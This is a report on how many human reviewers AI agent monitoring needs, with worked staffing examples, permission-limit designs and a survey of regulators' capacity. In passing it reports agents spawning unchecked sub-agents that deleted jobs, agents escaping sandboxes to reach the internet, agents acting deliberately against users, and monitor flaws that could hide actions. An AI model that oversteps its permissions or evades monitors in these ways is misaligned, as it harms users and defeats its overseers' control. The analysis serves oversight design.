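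The saving comes entirely from the assumption about where the violations are. The other 98,000 runs still contain one violation a day, and finding one by random sampling would require reading about 294,000 runs. If the company has misjudged the risk and the worst violations are in that group, it will read 1,500 runs carefully and learn nothing about those violations.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors read different shares of different kinds of internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, reports that one monitor read all of the model's output from common agent programs when the model was reasoning at length. Another read 25% of traffic in which common coding agents made potentially consequential tool calls, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. The cybersecurity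 incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all fell in the 0.2% category.

If the 0.2% refers to whole runs, the monitor would have had about a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten runs that broke the rules. If it refers to single exchanges, the monitor would probably have read a few from a very long run, but out of context. Either way, the incidents were in a category that Anthropic had treated as fairly safe. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. Human reviewers are too expensive for a company to expand their work as widely, so it should keep reviewing a small random sample from the categories it considers safe and review a category more heavily when a problem is found there.

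### Longer runs, wider permissions and missing records

The example also assumes that the agent and its records stay as they are. If its runs become twice as long, each takes twice as long to read, and a monitor that checks every action has twice as many chances to raise a false alert. The share of harmless runs it flags then rises from 1% to almost 2%. With about 1,994 alerts at 20 minutes each, the company needs 111 reviewers, four times as many as before, for the same number of runs. A monitor that points to the suspicious step can reduce the reading time if the reviewer can judge that step without reading the earlier ones.

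Wider permissions can have a similar effect without any change in length. Suppose the company lets its email agent issue refunds and adds a monitor for them, which also flags 1% of harmless runs. If the two monitors err independently, there are again about 1,994 alerts. Reviewers must also check payment records, which raises the average review from ten minutes to 15, so the company needs 84 people. These numbers assume that refunds cause no additional violations. If they do, each one may take hours to resolve, and reviewers will want to check doubtful payments more carefully than doubtful emails, which they could dismiss after a glance.

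Poor logs also add to review time, though less visibly. If 15% of alerts take another 45 minutes because someone has to find an approval in a chat archive, the average rises to almost 17 minutes per alert and the number of reviewers needed rises from 28 to 47. Adding an approval field to the log would probably cost less than paying 19 more reviewers. If the approval isn't recorded anywhere, adding reviewers won't help, as Nian and colleagues showed.

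The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes such a case. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletion. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

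### A deadline for the response

A deployment may need more reviewers to meet a response deadline than to handle its average daily workload. With the 0.01% false alert rate, the example company has 14 alerts a day, which is less than half of one person's work. If it requires a response within 30 minutes at any hour, someone must always be on duty. Covering three eight-hour shifts a day takes five employees, each working 220 days a year. They spend most of their paid time waiting, but about one alert in ten still arrives while the person on duty is busy with another. The deadline adds much less to the staffing of a large team, since 28 reviewers can be spread across the day.

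Starting the review on time is also only part of the response. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time until the monitor flags the action, the time until a person starts the review, and the time until somebody fixes the problem. When an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet in September 2026, the first two stages took a total of 18 minutes, and stopping the run took another two and a half hours. More reviewers would have shortened the delay by at most three minutes, but giving the reviewer on duty the authority and the means to stop a run might have eliminated much of the rest.

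Anthropic has reported that human reviewers almost always review the flagged transcripts selected for them within a week. That is fast enough for learning how its models behave, but far too slow to stop an agent that is still running. A company that wants to do both needs different staff for each purpose and has to calculate the number of reviewers separately.

### If runs double and staff do not

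With 200,000 runs a day, the example company would have about 2,009 alerts and need 56 reviewers. To manage with 28, it could halve the false alert rate to 0.5% or halve the time per alert to five minutes. It could also combine smaller reductions in both, for instance to a rate of 0.71% and about seven minutes per alert. If runs doubled every year for three years and the time per alert stayed the same, the false alert rate would have to fall to 0.125%.

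If agents committed violations half as often, the company would have less harm to deal with but would need the same number of reviewers. It would have only about four fewer alerts out of 2,009, because nearly all alerts come from harmless runs.

The random sample can stay the same size when volume doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 runs a day. Its size depends on the violation rate that the company wants to detect, so 2,995 clean runs support the same claim at either volume. But a limit of one violation in 1,000 runs allows up to 100 undetected violations a day at the old volume and 200 at the new one. To keep the limit at 100 a day, the company has to double the sample too.

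### Is there an accepted ratio?

There appears to be no accepted number of reviewers per agent or per thousand runs. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load but don't give a number for it, and Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI still lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Financial auditors and security teams have been sampling and handling alerts for much longer, but a ratio borrowed from either would apply only if the base rate, false alerts and time per case were similar. Differences in these can change the number of reviewers needed from less than one to more than a hundred.

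One agent can also need much more review than another with nearly the same accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If those shares held for 100,000 runs a day and each review took ten minutes, the first system would need 267 more reviewers than the second.

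Large developers have published figures that show how they keep the work manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's coding monitor produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day. If each takes ten minutes, one person could review a day's alerts in little more than an hour, so OpenAI's system resembles the example with the 0.01% false alert rate.

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 556 reviewers with 30 productive hours a week. Automated filters and summaries narrow them down to the 50 or so that people do read, which take a little over eight hours at the same rate. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. The discarded transcripts may well be almost all false alerts. Anthropic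 could check by having people read a random sample of them. Reading 300 would take 50 hours and would probably reveal any kind of real violation that makes up at least 1% of the discarded transcripts.

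## How can permissions be matched to the review available?

A company that cannot hire more reviewers can give its current ones less to review by limiting what its agents may do. Many people who work with agents instead widen the permissions so that they have fewer prompts to answer.

### How permissions grow in use

Claude Code users can write a standing rule that lets the agent run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule, and the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of active users allowed every command. Another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. Thus, about 97% of the users who had written a rule had written one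 with almost no limit.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Claude Code ignores the broadest permission rules while auto mode is on but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Surveys by financial regulators are a better guide to what companies allow agents to do in customer service or payments than developers' habits on their own computers. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 firms in 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The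 Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. These figures may be too low, because firms have a reason to sound cautious when their own regulator asks.

CIO Dive cites a much higher figure from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. The two surveys probably differ mainly in how they define autonomy, since an agent that looks up a record without asking has some autonomy. The regulators' narrower question is more useful for estimating review work.

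The UK survey also gives some reason to doubt that firms revisit permissions after granting them. Many firms reported human approval and review before deployment, but far fewer reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review. In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local licensed affiliates. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language news report, 30% were using agents, but 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems. When one of those firms turns a question-answering tool into an agent, much of the access the agent needs may already be in place.

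### Limits that leave less to review

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents are risky because they combine four properties, each manageable alone. Agents read content that strangers may have written, continue tasks by themselves, accept extensions, and have access to files, passwords and other systems. The paper proposes a design without testing it, but its list is a practical starting point for cutting permissions. The customer-email agent has to read strangers' emails and would be of little use if it couldn't work alone. It doesn't need extensions, and it needs much less access than a general database login would give it.

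The company could, for instance, let the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote in. A query could then no longer return a second customer with the same name, and reviewers would not have to check emails for other people's data from the company's database. They would still have to check what the courier sends. The agent would fail at a few legitimate requests, such as a woman's question about a parcel on her husband's account.

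Access that expires leaves investigators fewer runs to search after an incident, but somebody has to renew it. Renewing five permissions for each of 40 agents every quarter means 800 renewals a year, or 200 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Granting access for a single task, and ending it when the task ends, avoids most of this work.

With a read-only default, the agent may look things up and write drafts but not send or change anything. Reviewers then have no wrongful payments or deletions to look for, although a query to an outside service can still disclose data. This restriction barely hinders an agent that writes internal reports, but for the email agent it only shifts work to the staff who must send its drafts. At eight seconds per email, the pace of Yan's participants, staff would hardly read the drafts, and sending 100,000 a day would still take about 222 hours. That would require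 37 people, compared with 28 reviewers for the alerts in the earlier example.

Making actions reversible gives reviewers more time to deal with alerts, though it doesn't reduce the number of alerts. If the mail server holds every email for half an hour, a reviewer who reaches the alert within that time can still cancel the email, but every customer waits longer for a reply. Similarly, a backup can keep deleted files for a month. Nothing similar works for data that the agent has already disclosed.

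Spending and rate limits cap the damage an agent can do between reviews. If an agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day, reviewers can check its payments once a day instead of within minutes, because it can lose no more than $5,000 between checks. Legitimate payments above the limit go to staff, who have more to handle and take longer as the limit gets lower. A limit per payment also needs a limit per customer, or the agent may split one large payment into several small ones.

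If an agent works in a sandbox, reviewers can ignore most of what it does there and check only what leaves it. But engineers have to build and maintain the sandbox, and an agent with only copied data can't serve real customers. The sandbox's boundary also needs monitoring, because agents may find ways through it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

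A company can also forbid some actions outright, so they need no review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who ban the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Bans cause users some inconvenience because they have to carry out any exceptions themselves. Bans work poorly when they cover a command instead of its effect, because a Python script can delete the same files as the forbidden command.

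Requiring human approval only for high-impact steps gives reviewers more time for each decision. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a tool that approved actions automatically about 90% of the time and sent anything sensitive to a person. With a tenth as many approvals, a reviewer could spend ten times as long on each in the same total time. The risk is that the tool misclassifies a dangerous action as routine and nobody sees it before it runs.

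The newsletter *Agents of Change, Indeed* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that relying on a person to oversee every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". The Hong Kong regulator doesn't require a person to approve every action, but wants controls to match an application's permissions and potential impact.

### A procedure for granting a permission

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance for organisations that deploy agents. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the guidance advises them to choose suitable tasks first, limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define checkpoints that require a person's approval.

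The FCA's guidance of 19 October 2026 describes what can happen when firms postpone such decisions. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before establishing clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and the controls firms added later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which led to gaps in auditability and documentation. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

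Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's examples create no new requirements and do not prescribe a single model. A firm therefore has to set its own numbers. It could first estimate the alerts and possible harm that a new permission would add, then test whether the log records enough to show if the agent followed the rules for that permission. If it does, the firm could assign reviewers and run a limited trial. Before the full launch, it would also set the backlog and detection delay at which it will withdraw the permission.

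### Refunds for the email agent

Suppose the company wants its email agent to issue refunds. Of the 100,000 runs a day, 5,000 involve a refund request. Staff now spend four minutes deciding each request, so the work takes 56 people. The company proposes to let the agent decide refunds of up to $50. These make up 4,000 of the requests, so the change would free about 44 people. All figures are illustrative.

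The first step is to estimate how many alerts a permission would add. If a monitor flags 1% of the agent's refunds, reviewers get 40 more alerts a day. Each alert takes 20 minutes because the reviewer has to open the payment records, so the alerts require 2.2 more reviewers. Refunds required 56 more reviewers in the earlier example because the monitor checked every run, whereas here it checks only runs in which the agent issues a refund.

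The possible harm depends on the limits. If the payment system returns money only to the card that paid, and never more than the order cost, a planted instruction can't send money to a thief, but a dishonest customer could still get a refund for a parcel that arrived intact. With a cap of 400 refunds an hour, the agent can pay out at most $20,000 before somebody has had an hour to notice and stop a problem.

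Next, the company checks whether the log can decide each rule:

| Rule | What the log must contain | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is no larger than the order | Refund amount and order price | A program |
| Each order gets one refund at most | Order number for every refund, including those issued by staff | A program |
| The money goes back to the original card | A reference to the card in both payments | A program |
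| A manager approves refunds above $50 | Approver, time and exact amount, from a system separate from the agent | A program |
| The parcel was late, damaged or missing | The customer's message and photos, and the courier's reply as the agent received it | A person |

Someone who did not build the system can test whether the logs contain enough information by reviewing those of 30 simulated refunds, ten of which break a rule. If the tester can't tell from the log alone whether a refund broke a rule, the company adds the missing field before it grants the permission.

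The company must also check the refunds that the agent refuses. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund never calls the refund tool, so a monitor that checks only issued refunds will not raise an alert. According to Legal 500, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority updated its guidance on customer-facing agents on 30 October 2026 and expects businesses to train and test agents to respect consumer rights and to maintain regular human oversight. A business remains responsible even if a supplier provides the agent.

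Reviewers should therefore also read 30 random cases a day, half of them refusals. These take 600 minutes and the alerts take 800, so four reviewers need to be on duty, which requires seven employees once days off are included. The permission still frees about 40 people on an average day. At least one reviewer on each shift needs the authority to switch off the refund tool without asking a manager whose targets depend on those savings.

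A 30-day trial with 200 refunds a day would produce 6,000 refunds. If reviewers read 300 of them at random and find no violations, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 breaks a rule, provided the reviewers notice every violation. At full scale, there could still be up to 40 wrong refunds a day, costing at most $2,000. If each of the 40 people costs $200 a day, the company would save $8,000 a day, so it could reasonably go ahead. Showing that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong would take ten times as much reading. That is hard to justify for $50 refunds but might be worthwhile for $5,000 ones.

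The trial also tests the company's guesses. At a 1% false alert rate, 6,000 harmless refunds should produce about 60 false alerts. If they produce 120, the full launch will need more reviewers than planned.

Finally, the company decides what would make it withdraw the permission, such as a backlog of 80 refund alerts or any wrong refund that goes unnoticed for more than a week. Suppose a model update doubles the false alert rate to 2%. Reviewing the 80 alerts a day then takes 1,600 minutes and the random cases another 600, but four reviewers have only 1,440 minutes. The backlog grows by 38 alerts a day and passes the 80-alert limit on the third day.

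A team under pressure could delay this by not reading the random cases. The backlog would then grow by only eight alerts a day and take ten days to reach the limit, but nobody would be looking for what the monitor missed. Unread random cases must count towards the backlog too.

The company can withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds only if people are available to do the work. If it has dismissed the 44 employees, withdrawing the permission would leave 4,000 customers a day waiting. It could keep some trained staff in other roles, or lower the agent's limit from $50 to $20 before withdrawing the permission. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, similarly recommend a range of responses when an agent exceeds its authority, from narrower permissions to suspension or decommissioning.

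Setting these conditions in advance is also close to the "continuous, conditional assurance" of agents that the FCA calls for. In further guidance, described in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress.

### What developers did when review fell behind

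Anthropic faced a similar problem in spring 2026 with its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models train. Anthropic says it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide every flagged case, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged over 10% of the environments, and let those back in only after repairs and a new certification. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than they should have been.

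Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The moves started in April, more than three months before Anthropic found the July incidents (Fortune, 2026), so those incidents did not cause them, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the two together. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. By Anthropic's own account, the effort missed evaluations, particularly those run by outside firms, where the July incidents occurred. The added engineers therefore did little for evaluations, which nobody had assigned to them.

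After those incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, but both have resumed. Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to have the model look for a way out under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since an agent with an impossible task often looks for other routes. In the prompt, evaluators should tell the model not to access the internet instead of saying that it has no access.

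The pause in Anthropic's higher-risk training environments lasted several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

OpenAI restricted its agents' permissions more directly. It says that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In mid-August, many workloads for Astra, then its upcoming model, were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

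After a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI paused again, this time stopping reinforcement learning on its most capable models and its own staff's use of them, including with tools. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, after fixing the flaws that its attacking agents had found. The agents had not found a route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. That is reassuring, but they may have found routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected.

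The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had not yet verified OpenAI's fixes when it announced the restart on 23 October, and that one of the flaws they had found could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI had also been reviewing its models' past activity since July and had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. It apparently restored its agents' permissions before finishing this review.

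Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, Anthropic's criteria for reassigned teams and OpenAI's checks of individual workloads are more encouraging than the length of their pauses. But each company decided for itself when it had met its standards, and both face commercial pressure to resume.

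### The case against tight limits

Companies that restrict their agents lose some of the output they bought them for. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it had finished three pull requests when it stopped at 5 a.m. This could not have happened if somebody had needed to approve each step.

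The 25% is the vendor's own figure, and people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive. More pull requests also mean more code to review. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share reviewed by people fell as output rose, so part of the gain may have come from skipping review.

A stronger objection is that people work around limits they find unreasonable. At Gusto, permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks, and the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without checks suggests this is common. A strict policy that many employees evade may well protect a company less than a looser one they follow. But this objection applies mainly to frequent prompts. A spending cap or a database login with narrow permissions doesn't interrupt anyone until the agent reaches the limit, and a user can't dismiss it with a click.

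Tight limits can also delay useful deployments. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, in discussions with financial firms in late 2025, cautious risk teams were said to be slowing some AI projects, partly because the teams lacked people with the right skills. Participants disagreed on whether the caution was excessive. Several expected traditional model validation to become unsustainable as agents spread, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. This may be the only practical approach for large numbers of agents, but it depends on monitoring after deployment, which was less common than checks beforehand in the 2026 survey.

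Even enthusiastic users of auto mode still check some work themselves. The Nuro engineer uses it for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, he checks the review before it is sent. An engineer at Gusto verifies every tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic selected these customers to promote auto mode, so the checks they kept are probably better evidence than their praise.

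## Have regulators and outside auditors received matching resources?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself when it was safe to restore its agents' permissions. To check such a decision, an outside body needs legal powers, access to the evidence and enough skilled staff to examine it. The EU has expanded the powers of its main AI regulator much faster than the regulator's staff. In the UK and the US, outside access to AI developers' systems still depends largely on the developers' consent.

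### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that most agents run on. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Forkast, a trade news site, adds that the office can inspect a developer's premises.

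Staff numbers have changed much less. When the Commission announced the AI Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 in 2026, before enforcement began. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. These figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Forkast puts the total at about 165 after a later round of hiring, roughly 18% above the 2024 plan.

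Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its future enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office's total of 165 staff includes people who do other work. If the safety unit is the closest match to what Pour Demain had in mind, that unit would have to quadruple in size. The gap is probably smaller, since lawyers and compliance staff also supervise models.

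METR's first cross-industry risk assessment, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. If each took roughly five people three months, investigating all 44 would occupy 55 people for a year, more than the entire 40-person safety unit. METR wants such investigations only for the worst incidents. The unit could handle a few of these a year alongside its other work, but would have to choose them carefully.

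The office is also taking on work beyond models. A Council of the EU document on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, lists centralising oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models in the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices when one company provides both the model and the system, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce them for most other systems. The AI Office would therefore enforce these rules for a model developer's own coding agent, while a national authority would do so for an email agent that a retailer builds on a rented model.

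The Commission acknowledges that enforcement will depend on member states properly designating national authorities and giving them adequate resources. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement at both the EU and national levels. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, and its role is advisory, so it adds expertise more than inspection time.

### Other public bodies

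The table below compares the main bodies. "Missing" means that the comparison lacks a dated official figure, and the body may well publish one.

| Body | Work added by 2026 | Staff | Budget | Access and powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforcing rules for general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Over 140, later about 165 | Missing | Can demand documents and model access, and impose fines |
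| National authorities in the EU | Enforcing AI Act rules for most other systems | Missing | Missing | Powers under the AI Act and national law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing frontier models, tracking agent tools | Missing | Missing | Access by agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing frontier models | Missing | Missing | Access by agreement with developers |
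| Data protection regulators | Applying existing law to agents that handle personal data | Missing | Missing | Can investigate and fine |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | Supervising firms that use agents, plus about 60,000 more firms from 2028 | Missing | Missing | Can demand records from regulated firms and fine them |

The table has too many gaps to show whether these bodies as a group have kept pace, but it does show that they face different limits. The UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce test models that developers agree to share. More staff would let them test those models more thoroughly, but would not entitle them to records that a developer wants to withhold. The EU AI Office was in a similar position until August 2026. Virkkunen said in her reply that developers would then have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, provide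 access to their models.

Financial and data protection regulators already have strong powers, but most of their staff joined to do other work. The UK's financial, competition, communications and data protection regulators said in a joint statement that organisations deploying agents must comply with existing law. According to National Law Review (2026), they warned that they "will not hesitate to use their powers". Applying existing law makes them responsible for agents without the funding debate that new legislation often brings.

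The UK's Serious Fraud Office is investing in proactive intelligence with £8.3 million of additional funding, and it promises an AI roadmap in its business plan. If an investigator costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the funding would pay for 83 investigators for one year. But the money is for finding fraud in general, so little of it may go to examining companies' AI agents.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's new firms

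The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms. It is also preparing to supervise about 60,000 legal and accounting firms for anti-money-laundering purposes from 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. If the two groups don't overlap, the total will be about 95,500, or 2.7 times as many firms as now. The FCA would then need 2.7 times its current staff to keep the same number of firms per employee.

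The FCA almost certainly doesn't need that many staff, because it will supervise the new firms for only one purpose and many of them are probably small. A staff-to-firm ratio counts a two-person accountancy practice the same as an international bank, though the practice takes far less supervision. It also leaves out how many agents a firm uses and what they are allowed to do. The ratio is more useful for tracking one regulator over time, because a sudden drop shows that either the work per firm or the method of supervision must change.

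The FCA has announced that it intends to become an "agentic regulator" and is building AI tools to oversee the 60,000 firms. Suppose a proper review of one firm takes two working days. Reviewing every firm once a year would take about 545 people, each working 220 days. If an AI tool could identify the 5% of firms that most need attention, about 27 people could review them. The other 57,000 firms would get no human review that year, so the quality of oversight would depend on how accurately the tool selects firms.

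In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a June 2026 speech, the FCA said it was exploring a second agent, the "first responder", to tackle market abuse faster. The agent would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. The FCA's data sets grow by a billion rows a day, far more than people could read, so software has to do the first search with or without an agent. The agent could add capacity by gathering evidence on whatever conventional software flags.

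Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 firms each day, and each alert takes an hour to check. Checking the 90 alerts would take 15 people six productive hours each. If the agent assembled the relevant records and cut each check to 20 minutes, five people could do the work. That saving would fit the FCA's stated aim of freeing supervisors for more complex tasks. But those five people would be judging a case the agent had assembled, and they may be inclined to accept its conclusion.

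### Who checks the regulator's agents?

The FCA's own staff have to do the first check. The National Audit Office audits the FCA's accounts, an independent commissioner considers complaints against it, and firms can challenge many enforcement decisions before a tribunal. None of these outside bodies is set up to read an agent's runs routinely.

Complaints and appeals also reveal only some of the errors. A firm that the agent wrongly accuses has every reason to object, but one that it wrongly clears does not, and the customers harmed by that firm may not know that an agent reviewed it. An agent could therefore miss many violations while generating few complaints.

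The FCA could test its agent the way a company tests its own monitor, by having people review a random sample of the firms the agent cleared and by planting known violations in test data. An outside body could then check the results of both tests without reading the billion rows.

The Mills Review, a 2026 study of how AI might change retail finance, recommended that the FCA adopt AI-enabled supervision. It also recognised that the FCA would have to set tolerances and thresholds so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risk-taking. A threshold that suits honest firms may let more abuse through, so somebody outside the team running the FCA's agent should probably approve the threshold. The FCA tells firms that adding governance after deployment is "the wrong way around", so firms could fairly expect the FCA to have governance in place before it deploys its own AI.

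### New demand for outside audits

Governments can also require or encourage private audits, which cost them less than hiring inspectors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol on a public register, where people could report an auditor's misconduct.

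These proposals affect audit capacity differently. An annual duty creates steady demand, so firms have a reason to train auditors. Legal protection also creates demand, but developers may look for the most lenient certifier. A register would let governments count auditors and exclude those with a record of poor work, but it would not train new ones.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could apparently satisfy the pledge by partnering only with an evaluator, who may test what a model can do without examining records of what the company's agents have done. The Associated Press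 reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. A company that breaks the accord faces criticism but no legal penalty.

### How many auditors are there, and who pays them?

There is no reliable count of people qualified to audit AI agents, partly because no common licence defines "qualified". The known demand is already large compared with the teams doing the most detailed work. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic. If all six signatories of the accord wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people who can read model transcripts, test safeguards and recognise when an evaluation has gone wrong.

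Public bodies draw on the same experts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR works with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by a US government agency, and gives technical support to the European AI Office. Sharing expertise spreads knowledge quickly, but a regulator that relies on METR to assess a company METR has also audited does not get a second opinion.

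METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and computing credits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access and credits, and donations may not grow with the number of audits that laws require.

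A commercial market for audits would probably grow faster. Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to sell Claude-based services to its clients. That income may be small for a company of Accenture's size, but outsiders would need to know how Accenture separates its evaluation and sales teams before they could judge its independence.

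Standards for auditing AI agents are uneven. Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a companion standard sets requirements for the bodies that issue it. The certificate covers the company's management system, such as its policies and responsibilities, but does not establish that a particular agent stayed within its permissions. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same agent and disagree about how many runs to sample or how many missed violations would mean failure.

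METR prefers to assess a developer's whole company at regular intervals. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. An assessment tied to a release can miss agents that only the developer's own staff use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried the company-wide approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

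### What investigators need, and what OpenAI allowed

Auditors can fail for lack of access even when they have plenty of time. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR listed what independent investigators should have. The table compares that list with what Wijk and colleagues received when they examined the attack at OpenAI's offices.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What the team had at OpenAI |
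|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

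METR adds that retraining models with parts of the training data removed would help identify which parts influenced the behaviour. This would cost far more than reading transcripts, and normally only the developer could do it.

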